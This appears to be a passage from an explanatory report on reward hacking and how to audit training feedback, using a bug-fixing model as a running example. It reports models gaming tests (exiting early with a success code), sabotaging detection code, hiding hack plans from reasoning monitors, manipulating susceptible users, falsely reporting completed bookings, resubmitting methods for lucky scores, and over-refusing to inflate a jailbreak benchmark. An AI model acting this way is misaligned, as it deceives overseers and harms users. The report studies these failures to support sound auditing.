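Suppose the coding model can repair the bug, which is worth 2, and update the documentation, which is worth 1. The tests give 1 for the repair and nothing for the documentation. If the model must either always or never do each task, there are four policies. Doing neither, only the documentation, only the repair, and both have intended rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and proxy rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1. The proxy ties some policies that differ in intended reward, but it never reverses the order of two policies, so it is unhackable. If the documentation were worth 3, the proxy would be hackable, because the tests would reward the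 repair alone more than the documentation alone, even though the documentation would be worth more.

Now let the model do each task some of the time.

| Policy | Repairs the bug | Updates the documentation | Proxy reward | Intended reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 100% | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Second | 40% | 0% | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The second policy has a higher proxy reward than the first but half the intended reward, so the same proxy is now hackable. If $x$ is the share of bugs repaired and $y$ the share of documentation updated, the proxy is $x$ and the intended reward is $2x+y$. If $x$ rises slightly and $y$ falls by more than twice as much, the proxy rises and the intended reward falls. Such a change always exists unless the two formulas increase fastest in exactly the same direction.

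Skalse and colleagues prove that in any environment with finitely many states and actions, if the policies can vary slightly in every direction, an unhackable proxy must either rank them all exactly as the intended reward does or give them all the same value. The result still holds when only policies that score almost perfectly on the proxy are considered, because those can vary slightly too.

With finitely many policies, other unhackable proxies exist, as in the first version of the example. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrected this result by requiring that the policies not all lie on one line when plotted by how often they take each action in each state. Along a line, a reward can only rise, fall or stay constant, so any two rewards that vary rank the policies in either the same order or exactly the reverse order.

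Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked. Their definition calls a proxy hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order to the intended reward, including policies that training would never reach. It also treats a nearly perfect proxy like a useless one. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition closer to practice, in which hacking happens when a proxy correlates with the intended reward under a reference policy, but optimising the proxy leads to a lower intended reward than that policy had.

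### How far to optimise

If the proxy is imperfect but useful, some optimisation should help and too much should hurt. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where further optimisation starts to hurt. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement to label the data for smaller proxy models, then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

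The simplest method they used was best-of-$n$ selection, which samples $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Its distance from the starting policy is $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, where $D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \ln n - (n-1)/n$. The change in the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d(a - bd),$$

where $a$ describes how useful the proxy is at first and $b$ how quickly it misleads. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, the true reward peaks at $d = 5$, where it is 2.5 above the start, and returns to zero at $d = 10$. Reaching that peak would take about 200 billion samples, so a team with this proxy would never see a decline from best-of-$n$. With $b = 0.25$, the peak is at $d = 2$, or about 150 samples. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak, so finding it requires an oracle reward.

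For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues found the form $d(a - b\ln d)$, with its own constants. Reinforcement learning moved the policy further from its starting point than best-of-$n$ did, both to improve and to overoptimise. Penalising this distance raised the proxy score at a given distance but did not measurably raise the gold score. Larger policies gained less from optimisation than smaller ones and overoptimised about as much.

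Later work confirmed the general pattern. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the logarithmic form also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Correcting for length, an easy feature to exploit, didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) replaced the original formula with one derived from information theory. The new formula explains 97% to 99% of the variation in the paper's experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters.

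All these curves measure quality with a model or a model's verdicts, so they miss any fault that the measuring model also misses. The curves are also smooth, whereas hacking can start suddenly. Skalse and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which the true reward rose with the proxy and then collapsed. A team that extrapolated from the early part of such a run would expect further gains.

### Flattery in GPT-4o

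On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, markedly more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the sycophancy to several adjustments that had each looked beneficial. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the adjustments weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

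Suppose, for example, that the main signal scores candid criticism at 0.8 and flattery at 0.6, while users' ratings score them at 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight $w$, flattery gets the higher total when $0.6 + 0.9w > 0.8 + 0.5w$, or $w > 0.5$. Near that threshold, a small change in the weight alone can reverse which answer training reinforces. Flattery also takes little skill, and a chat model already produces some of it, so it would rank high in a comparison of strategies.

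OpenAI's offline evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific evaluation for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The trial relied on user approval, as the new reward did, so it was poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to win approval. OpenAI's explanation is retrospective and doesn't isolate how much the ratings contributed to the sycophancy.

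### What else the policy learns

A model that learns to cheat on tests may also change in ways unrelated to tests. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025). They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tasks, then trained it on coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were exploitable. One trick was to end the program with a success code before the tests could fail.

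The model learned to cheat, and its behaviour on unrelated evaluations worsened at about the same time. It cooperated with malicious requests and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time, although training had never rewarded sabotage. Ordinary safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but the misalignment persisted in agentic tasks.

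Adding one line to the training instructions to say that the hack was permitted reduced the misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model still hacked in over 99% of attempts. The researchers' explanation is that the model learned from pretraining text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, so cheating against instructions makes it more like a character who would also deceive or sabotage. When cheating is permitted, the model is only doing as asked.

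This technique, called inoculation prompting, limits how the hacking generalises but doesn't make the coding model useful. The software team would still get fixes that fool the tests, so it would also have to repair the tests. The researchers deliberately made hacking likely through the documents and their choice of environments. Their experiment shows that hacking can lead to other misconduct, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

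### Penalties that teach concealment

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before answering, and these often reveal a plan to cheat. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used a second model to monitor a reasoning model during training on coding tasks. The monitor caught 95% of the main hacks when it could read the reasoning, but 60% when it could see only the actions.

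The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. With enough training, the model still hacked at a significant rate but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning, so the monitor lost most of its value.

Comparing the average reward of each strategy would have predicted this. Suppose a hack earns 1 if the monitor misses it and 0 otherwise. At the detection rates above, a hack with an openly stated plan earns 0.05 on average, and one whose plan doesn't appear in the reasoning earns 0.40. If honest work succeeds on 10% of hard tasks, it earns 0.10. The penalty makes the open hack worse than honest work, but the silent hack is still the best option. Deducting 1 for each detected hack would give even the silent hack a negative average reward at these rates (0.40 − 0.60 = −0.20), but only until the policy found hacks that the monitor detects less often.

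Baker and colleagues recommend against strong optimisation pressure on the reasoning. As of September 2026, OpenAI likewise keeps reasoning from automated graders. Developers can still read it to find hacks and repair the environment, because the reward doesn't depend on its content.

The separation is only partial. A reward for the final answer also reinforces the reasoning that came before it, and the same parameters produce both, so a model trained to give innocent-looking answers may start to write innocent-looking reasoning. Developers also apply some selection pressure if they repeatedly discard models whose reasoning looks bad. The graders also lose evidence that would have let them catch more than a third of the hacks.

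### Changing the evaluator's mind

A policy can also raise its score by changing the person who gives it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training models on ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy conversations and booking assistance. The models reliably developed harmful behaviour, including encouraging self-destructive choices and falsely claiming that a booking had succeeded.

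Even when only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. Suppose manipulation raises a susceptible user's rating by 0.5 and lowers anyone else's by 0.2. Manipulating everyone would lower the average rating by 0.186, but manipulating only the susceptible 2% would raise it by 0.01. Training therefore rewards telling users apart, and a test on typical users would miss the manipulation. Additional safety training and filtering by AI judges helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others.

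The users were language models, so the experiment doesn't measure how easily people give in. The GPT-4o update a few months later involved real users' ratings, but OpenAI reported that the model flattered users in general, not that it targeted a susceptible few.

### Rewarding one step at a time

Influencing an evaluator often takes several steps, where an early action earns nothing itself but makes a later reward easier to get. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such plans, because it credits each action with the rewards that follow. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) proposed removing that credit in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". If $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the two methods train the action at that step towards

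$$\underbrace{r_t + r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \dots}_{\text{ordinary}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{r_t + \operatorname{approval}_t}_{\text{MONA}}.$$

The approval comes from an overseer who judges how useful the action looks for the future, without waiting for the results. The policy therefore no longer learns from whether its own long-term plan worked.

One of their experiments resembles the bug-fixing loop. A model first writes tests for a programming task and then writes code that has to pass them. Ordinary training rewards the tests when the code later passes, so the model learns to write tests that are easy to satisfy. Under MONA, the reward for the tests depends only on the overseer's approval, not on whether the code later passes. In this experiment, MONA prevented the multi-step hack without anyone having to detect it.

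MONA's drawback is that the policy can't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise. If a strange-looking test would have led to much better code, the policy could learn that from the results under ordinary training, but under MONA an overseer who sees no value in the test would reject it. The loss in performance depends on the overseer's foresight. The experiments used short tasks and a small simulated world, so they provide little evidence about the loss in long projects.

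MONA also does not prevent hacks that earn reward within a single step. The policy can still be rewarded for flattery that gets an immediate thumbs-up, or for a weak test that looks thorough to the overseer.

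## How is a feedback audit carried out?

A weak test that looks thorough to an overseer will also look thorough to an auditor who only reads it. An auditor therefore has to try out the feedback by running wrong fixes through the tests, having people judge what the policy writes, and repeating both after the policy changes. The order of the steps matters because false positives can't be counted until someone has defined a correct fix.

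| Step | Evidence that counts | Who or what should be independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Write down the intended reward | A definition with examples of right and wrong outputs, dated before training | Its authors, of anyone whose target is the pass rate |
| 2. Trace the source | A record of who or what produced each test, label and reference answer | Test writers, of the policy and its earlier versions |
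| 3. Map requirements to tests | For each requirement, a faulty output that fails because of it | Whoever makes the faulty outputs, of the test writers |
| 4. Measure errors | Judgements of accepted and rejected outputs from the current policy | Reviewers, of the verifier, whose verdicts they don't see |
| 5. Test for exploitable errors | A trick that keeps passing on new tasks | Attackers, of the verifier's authors |
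| 6. List likely proxies | How often the policy tries each strategy, and how often it passes | Whoever checks the list after training, of its authors |
| 7. Set conditions for stopping | Thresholds dated before the results | Whoever can stop the run, of whoever has the deadline |
| 8. Repeat | Fresh tasks, and outputs from the changed policy | The new sample, of any sample that guided repairs |

Few teams can find a separate person for every row. If the software team can bring in only one outsider, that person is best assigned to measuring errors, because an error rate depends on the judgement of whoever counts them. A wrong fix that passes the tests is evidence no matter who found it, since anyone can run it again.

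### Preparing the audit of the bug-fixing loop

The software team defines a fix as correct if the reported bug is gone, the program's other documented behaviour still works, and the fix opens no security hole. Two engineers then use this definition to grade the same 50 fixes separately. If they disagree on ten, or 20%, the definition is too vague to measure an error rate of 5%. The team should settle the disputed cases and add them to the definition as examples.

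The team traces the source of the tests and finds that engineers wrote most of them when they first repaired each bug, but a language model wrote the tests for the 200 newest bugs. If that model is an earlier version of the policy, its tests and the policy's fixes may be based on the same misreading of a bug report. The team labels the model-written tests so that it can compare their error rate with that of the engineers' tests.

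For each requirement, an engineer who didn't write the tests then breaks a working fix in a way that violates only that requirement. Mutation testing automates part of this. No test fails when the engineer adds a security hole, so the pass rate doesn't measure security. The team has to write new tests or send a sample of fixes to a security specialist.

### What a clean sample rules out

In the first round the suite accepts 10,000 fixes. Reviewers check 300 of them, chosen at random, and find none bad. If a share $q$ of the accepted fixes were bad, a clean sample would have probability $(1-q)^{300}$. Setting this to 5% gives

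$$q = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 0.0099,$$

so the team can be 95% confident that the bad share is below about 1%. For other sample sizes, $3/n$ is a good approximation.

If 1% of 10,000 accepted fixes are bad, that is still 100 bad fixes. A random sample of 300 would probably miss a rarer exploit. If the exploit were in 1 of every 1,000 accepted fixes, or ten in all, the sample would contain none of them with probability $0.999^{300} \approx 74\%$. Ten such fixes do little harm in the first round, but training can make them common later.

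The bound also depends on reviewers catching every bad fix. If they catch only 75%, the bound rises from 1% to 1.3%. If they always miss one kind of fault, the sample sets no limit on how common that fault is. The team can estimate the reviewers' detection rate by adding fixes with known faults to the ones they review, though planted faults may be easier to spot than the policy's own.

### Looking where exploits are likely

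The policy made 500 attempts on a group of hard bugs. Suppose that 23 of the 10,000 accepted fixes are bad, and that all 23 are for bugs in this group. About half of all random samples of 300 accepted fixes would then contain no bad fixes.

| Kind of fix | Attempts | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 30 |
| Wrong in ordinary ways | 440 | 13 |
| Catches every exception, which hides the bug | 10 | 10 |

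The team has reason to look here because, based on a comparison of strategies, training should reinforce tricks most strongly where honest attempts seldom pass. Reading all 53 accepted fixes takes less than a fifth of the work of reviewing the random sample, and reviewers who can recognise the bad fixes will find all 23.

An engineer then applies the exception-catching trick to 20 bugs that the policy hasn't seen. If the suite accepts the trick for all 20, the error is systematic and the policy can probably learn to use it. If the suite accepts it for only one, the trick depends on something particular to that bug.

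The error rates can't be calculated from the accepted fixes alone, so the reviewers also read a quarter of the 447 rejected fixes. They find 5 right ones, which suggests that about 20 of the 447 are right. The suite therefore accepts about 30 of 50 right fixes (60%) and 23 of 450 wrong ones (5%), and Youden's index $J$ is 0.55. Because the reviewers found only 5 right fixes in this sample, the true acceptance rate for right fixes could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%.

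AI agents can do part of this search. Gupta and Joshi report that, in the study of biases planted in a rubric judge, an auditing agent without access to the judge identified all six runs in which the policy had exploited the bias. They also cite a case where developers hardened the graders for tool-using agents, which cut the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing task success.

A targeted search that finds nothing is weak evidence that no trick exists, because a stronger attacker might still find one, as in Rajan's tests. The team also needs the random sample, because the targeted search gives no overall rate of bad fixes. The sample puts an upper limit on that rate but easily misses rare bad fixes, which the targeted search can find.

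### Following the oracle score through training

Suppose the team had trusted the clean sample and continued training. As in the earlier three-round example, each new model writes the same mix of fixes that the suite accepted from the previous model, and the suite accepts each kind of fix at the same rate as before. These are the results on the hard bugs.

| After round | Accepted by the suite | Right | $J$ on these fixes |
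|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 10% | 0.55 |
| 1 | 53% | 56% | 0.15 |
| 2 | 73% | 63% | −0.36 |
| 3 | 79% | 52% | −0.40 |
| 4 | 84% | 39% | −0.40 |

The pass rate rises every round, but the share of correct fixes peaks after round 2 and then falls. The team can see this decline only from the reviewers' verdicts, which serve as the oracle reward. Measuring $J$ on the current fixes gives an earlier warning, because $J$ is already negative after round 2, before the share starts to fall. With 300 fixes reviewed after each round, the measured share has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so the team would notice a fall from 63% to 52% but not a fall of 3 points.

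The team should write down its stopping conditions before the first round. It might decide to stop training on a group of bugs if $J$ is not clearly above zero, if the share of correct fixes falls by more than the sampling error, or if rerunning a protected copy of the tests gives a different score from the recorded one. Here the condition on $J$ stops the run after round 2. Without conditions set in advance, people who had just watched the pass rate climb from 11% to 73% would have to argue for stopping.

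After repairing the tests, the team should also restart from the original model, because 35% of the round 2 model's fixes for hard bugs use the trick, compared with 2% before training. If the repaired suite rejects the trick and accepts 90% of correct fixes, the same calculation gives 77% correct fixes after one round and 99% after two. This assumes that other wrong fixes still pass only by chance.

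The reviews have now influenced training, so the team needs fresh bugs for its final measurement. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate what happens when a loop scores a starting system and $N$ proposed changes, none of them an improvement, and accepts a change whenever it beats the best score so far. If the scoring errors are independent and follow the same distribution, the expected number of accepted changes is

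$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

With 99 proposals, that comes to an average of 4.2 accepted changes. If the errors are also normally distributed, the final score exceeds the starting score by an average of 2.51 standard deviations. For a model that repairs half of 200 test bugs, one standard deviation is 3.5 percentage points, so the score rises by almost 9 points even though the model has not improved. The effect is smaller when proposals are scored on the same bugs, because their errors are correlated. The expected gain is zero on bugs that were not used to select proposals, provided the scoring is unbiased.

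The team repeats the audit whenever the policy changes substantially or there is a new test suite, judge or training procedure. Pu and colleagues argue for repeating checks on systems that revise their own improvement procedure, because checks designed for the old procedure may not work for the new one.

### Auditing Anthropic's automated researchers

The same questions apply to a published loop. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes AI agents that look for ways to correct faults in other models. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. For each fault, five agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, used it to train a small open model for about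 30 minutes, and received a score. All five agents could see the scores when choosing what to try next. The loop improved the training methods, not the agents.

The scores came from three to five benchmarks per fault, most of them the work of outside researchers. Some used fixed rules and others used a language model as judge. For each benchmark $b$, the evaluator calculated how much of the distance to a perfect score the training had closed:

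$$\operatorname{closed}(b) = \frac{\operatorname{score}_b - \operatorname{baseline}_b}{1 - \operatorname{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these values. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the distance on three benchmarks, its geometric mean is 40%, while the ordinary average is 57%. A method that makes no progress on any one benchmark scores zero. The best methods scored between 26% for sycophancy and 96% for reward hacking.

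Using several benchmarks turned out to be necessary. The revised version of *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes a team of agents that worked on prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in the data it processes. When the team targeted a single benchmark, its method closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark, but 2.0% and −11.9% on two others.

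A similar experiment on jailbreaks showed that a single benchmark can reward a proxy. The easiest way to score well on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, was to refuse more requests of every kind. Methods that exceeded a limit on refusing harmless requests closed 80.1% of the distance on HarmBench, while methods that stayed within it closed 28.6%. Some trained models complied with as few as 6% of harmless requests.

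The agents never saw the test questions and didn't know which further benchmark the researchers had reserved for each fault. The researchers stored the reserved data under an operating system account that the agents couldn't read. The method with the highest score beat the untrained model on the reserved benchmark for all ten faults. But for power seeking and privacy, the reserved questions came from a benchmark that also supplied part of the agents' score, so those two results are weaker evidence of how the method performs in new situations.

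The researchers then used the reserved benchmark to choose among the leading methods. They acknowledge that this made it a validation set, and they used Petri, an open-source tool, as the final test. In Petri, one model stages conversations designed to bring out a fault, and a judge scores the result from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The chosen methods did better than the untrained models for almost every fault and conversation length.

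For two faults, the researchers also ran Petri on methods from different parts of the ranking, which is similar to taking an oracle score at several points in training. For deception, the Petri score improved from 8.1 for a method near the bottom to 5.4 for one in the middle, but the winner scored 5.7. For prompt injection, the scores in the same order were 7.8, 2.5 and 2.1. Most of the improvement had therefore occurred by the middle of the ranking, but four methods per fault are too few to distinguish a true plateau from slow further progress.

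**What the capability check could miss.** The evaluator disqualified a method if the trained model did clearly worse than the untrained one on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. "Clearly worse" meant that their 95% confidence intervals didn't overlap. On 200 questions, a model with 75% accuracy has an interval of about 6 points either way, so the two intervals overlap until the drop reaches about 12 points. Chen, Wen and Kirchner put the smallest drop that the check reliably catches at 11 to 13 points.

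Scores for following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop passed the check on its own. If training had no effect, all ten scores would fall by chance about once in 1,000 times. The evidence is weaker than that because the ten drops involved only five different models, so some runs shared a baseline. A real loss is still the likely explanation.

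Both models answered the same 200 questions, so comparing their answers question by question would have been a more sensitive check. Suppose training makes a model fail 30 questions it used to pass and pass 10 it used to fail. Its score drops by 10 percentage points, which the overlap rule allows. But if training made no difference, 40 changed answers would split 30 to 10 or more unevenly only about once in 500 times.

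The revised paper acknowledges part of this by saying that the methods "largely" preserve general capability, where the original said that they preserve it. Anthropic's public summary goes further than the revised paper, saying that the fixes did not degrade capabilities.

Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, reviewed their code before training, and made the final decision on suspected cheating afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both staged and judged the Petri conversations. If these models share a blind spot, none of the checks would expose it. A review of a random sample by people or by another developer's model would be useful.

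The cheating review confirmed 39 cases among 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The scoring system encouraged this by ranking methods on noisy scores and keeping the best. Scoring the top methods again on fresh questions would remove most of the benefit of a lucky score. The true number of cases could be higher, because the monitor may have missed some. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also point out that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

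The study did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and it measured only three kinds of general capability. Its method needs a benchmark, so it can't address faults that nobody has learned to measure. Its comparison with people was also uneven, because it compared the best of roughly 150 scored methods per fault with ideas from 28 researchers, who had up to eight hours per idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score.

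Another experiment more closely resembled a developer's own training. Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and the best result scored 65% on a Petri audit covering all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. However, the search was optimizing for the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and the 65% was the best of more than 50 attempts. Outside researchers can use the published code and benchmarks to repeat the experiments on small open models, but they would need Anthropic's early version of Opus 4.8 to repeat this one.

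### Existing frameworks

Two published frameworks each cover part of the procedure. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper et al., 2023) catalogues problems with the human feedback, the reward model and the policy, and separates those that better practice could solve from those that call for a different approach. An auditor can use the catalogue to list possible faults, but it doesn't measure them in a particular system. Gilbert and colleagues (2022) proposed Reward Reports, documents in which developers record what a learning system optimises and why, and which they update as the system changes. These suit the first and last steps of an audit. Neither framework specifies how many fixes the software team should review.

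Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that is closer to a measurement plan. They ask researchers to report the following, among other things:

- the verifier's exact version and settings, and separately the grader used for the final evaluation;
- false positive and false negative rates on the policy's own outputs, at the start and end of training;
- an oracle reward alongside the training reward, with results for both the final and the best version of the model;
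- control runs with random rewards and with rewards for format alone;
- results for each problem, for more than one model family, and on benchmarks newer than the model.

Evidence supports the protocol's requirement to use the policy's own outputs. Accuracy on a fixed set has some predictive value. In one cited study, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made a policy worse, and judges with 92% or more made it better. But in another, a verifier far more accurate than a standard rule-based checker improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. The protocol focuses on the verifier and has no step for deciding whether the intended reward was the right one or who may stop a run.

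Chen, Zhu and Zheng examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving and recorded whether each reported the kind of evidence its claims require.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Studies that report it |
|---|---|---|
| The final system is better | Results on tasks that played no part in selection | 54 of 90 |
| Gains build up over rounds | Scores from outside the loop at several rounds | 27 of the 45 that claim this |
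| The loop works repeatedly | At least two full reruns, each with an outside evaluation | 20 of 90 |
| The improvement procedure itself got better | Earlier and later procedures applied to the same starting system with equal resources | 4 of the 26 that claim this |

The claim in the last row is the most distinctive of recursive self-improvement and has the least support. When a system and its improvement procedure both change, it is unclear which change caused a gain. Suppose any procedure adds 10 points to system A and 80 points to system B. If the old procedure is used on A and the new one on B, the new one looks 70 points better even though the two are equally good. Separating the two effects requires a swap test, which runs both procedures from the same starting point. In a swap test of a system called MetaRSI, the original procedure added 4.9 points and the updated one added 7.2.

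The census also found cases where the two kinds of score did not match. In a self-play study, a model's own judge accepted more and more of its outputs, while their accuracy against a hidden answer key stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes to the robot's skills kept passing their tests, yet the robot never completed the task.

A missing report doesn't mean that a claim is false. A study also doesn't need a swap test if it claims only a better final system. The software team doesn't claim that its training procedure improves itself, so it can leave out the swap test, but it should report results on unused bugs and from at least two complete runs.

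### The cost of looking

If a careful review takes 20 minutes, checking 300 fixes takes 100 hours. At the $150 an hour that Chen, Wen and Kirchner paid their human researchers, each round costs $15,000. The targeted review of the 53 accepted fixes for hard bugs takes about 18 hours. A team with little money should therefore start with the targeted review and keep the large random samples for the first round, the last round and any round after a major change.

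Using models as auditors costs less but creates work for people. Wang and colleagues compared GPT 5.6 Luna, the auditor they used on the published runs, with several other models in their test on planted edits.

| Auditor | Planted tampering found | Harmless edits flagged | Cost of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
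| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

The trained Qwen model found nearly as much tampering as the best auditors, but only because it flagged almost everything. Among the other auditors, Sol cost about 30 times as much as Luna, and its detection rate was 12 points higher.

If Luna's rates carried over to the bug-fixing loop, it would flag about 7 of the 10 exploits among 10,000 accepted fixes, along with some 630 harmless fixes. Engineers would have to read about twice as many fixes as in the random sample, but they would almost certainly find the exploit, compared with a 26% chance with random sampling. This calculation assumes that Luna's misses are independent, but if Luna can't recognise this particular trick, it will miss all ten.

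### The audit as another proxy

An audit is imperfect, like the feedback it checks, because reviewers also have blind spots. A team that keeps adjusting its training until the audit comes out well is optimising for the audit, just as the policy optimises for the tests, though more slowly. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes the worst outcome, in which AI-run research contains systematic errors that neither people nor other systems notice, so developers are confident that a model is safe when it isn't. An audit that shares those errors would add to the false confidence.

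Chen, Zhu and Zheng express the problem as an equation. Let $b$ be the amount by which the judge used in training overrates a system, and $\lambda$ the extent to which the auditor shares that bias. If the auditor's other errors average out to zero, then

$$\text{audited gain} - \text{true gain} = \lambda \times (\text{final } b - \text{initial } b).$$

Suppose a judge overrates tidy code, and training on its scores raises the bias $b$ from 2 points to 12 while the true gain is 4 points. The judge's scores then rise by 14 points. An auditor that shares half the bias ($\lambda = 0.5$) would measure a gain of 9 points, and one that shares none of it would measure 4. The audit with $\lambda = 0.5$ still overstates the gain by 5 points, but the judge overstates it by 10. New test questions don't change $\lambda$, because the bias is in the grader.

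The objection is therefore a reason to choose auditors whose errors differ from the judge's and to limit how often their results influence training, but not a reason to rely on the training score alone. An audit can't reveal the judge's bias if the auditor fully shares it.

The census itself needed such a check. An AI assistant made the first pass through the papers, and a person independently coded a random sample of 30. A third reader reviewed their disagreements without knowing whose answer was whose, and sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases. In the checked sample, 45% of the self-improvement studies had tested their systems on tasks not used for selection. The figure was 60% in the full census, where nobody had checked most of the studies individually. Part of that difference could be chance, since the sample contained only 22 self-improvement studies.

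Estimating $\lambda$ requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias. The software team can use bugs that customers report again after a fix, because a customer's program fails regardless of how tidy the code is. For essays or personal advice, there may be no such reference. The auditor should then report the shared bias as unknown rather than assume it is zero.
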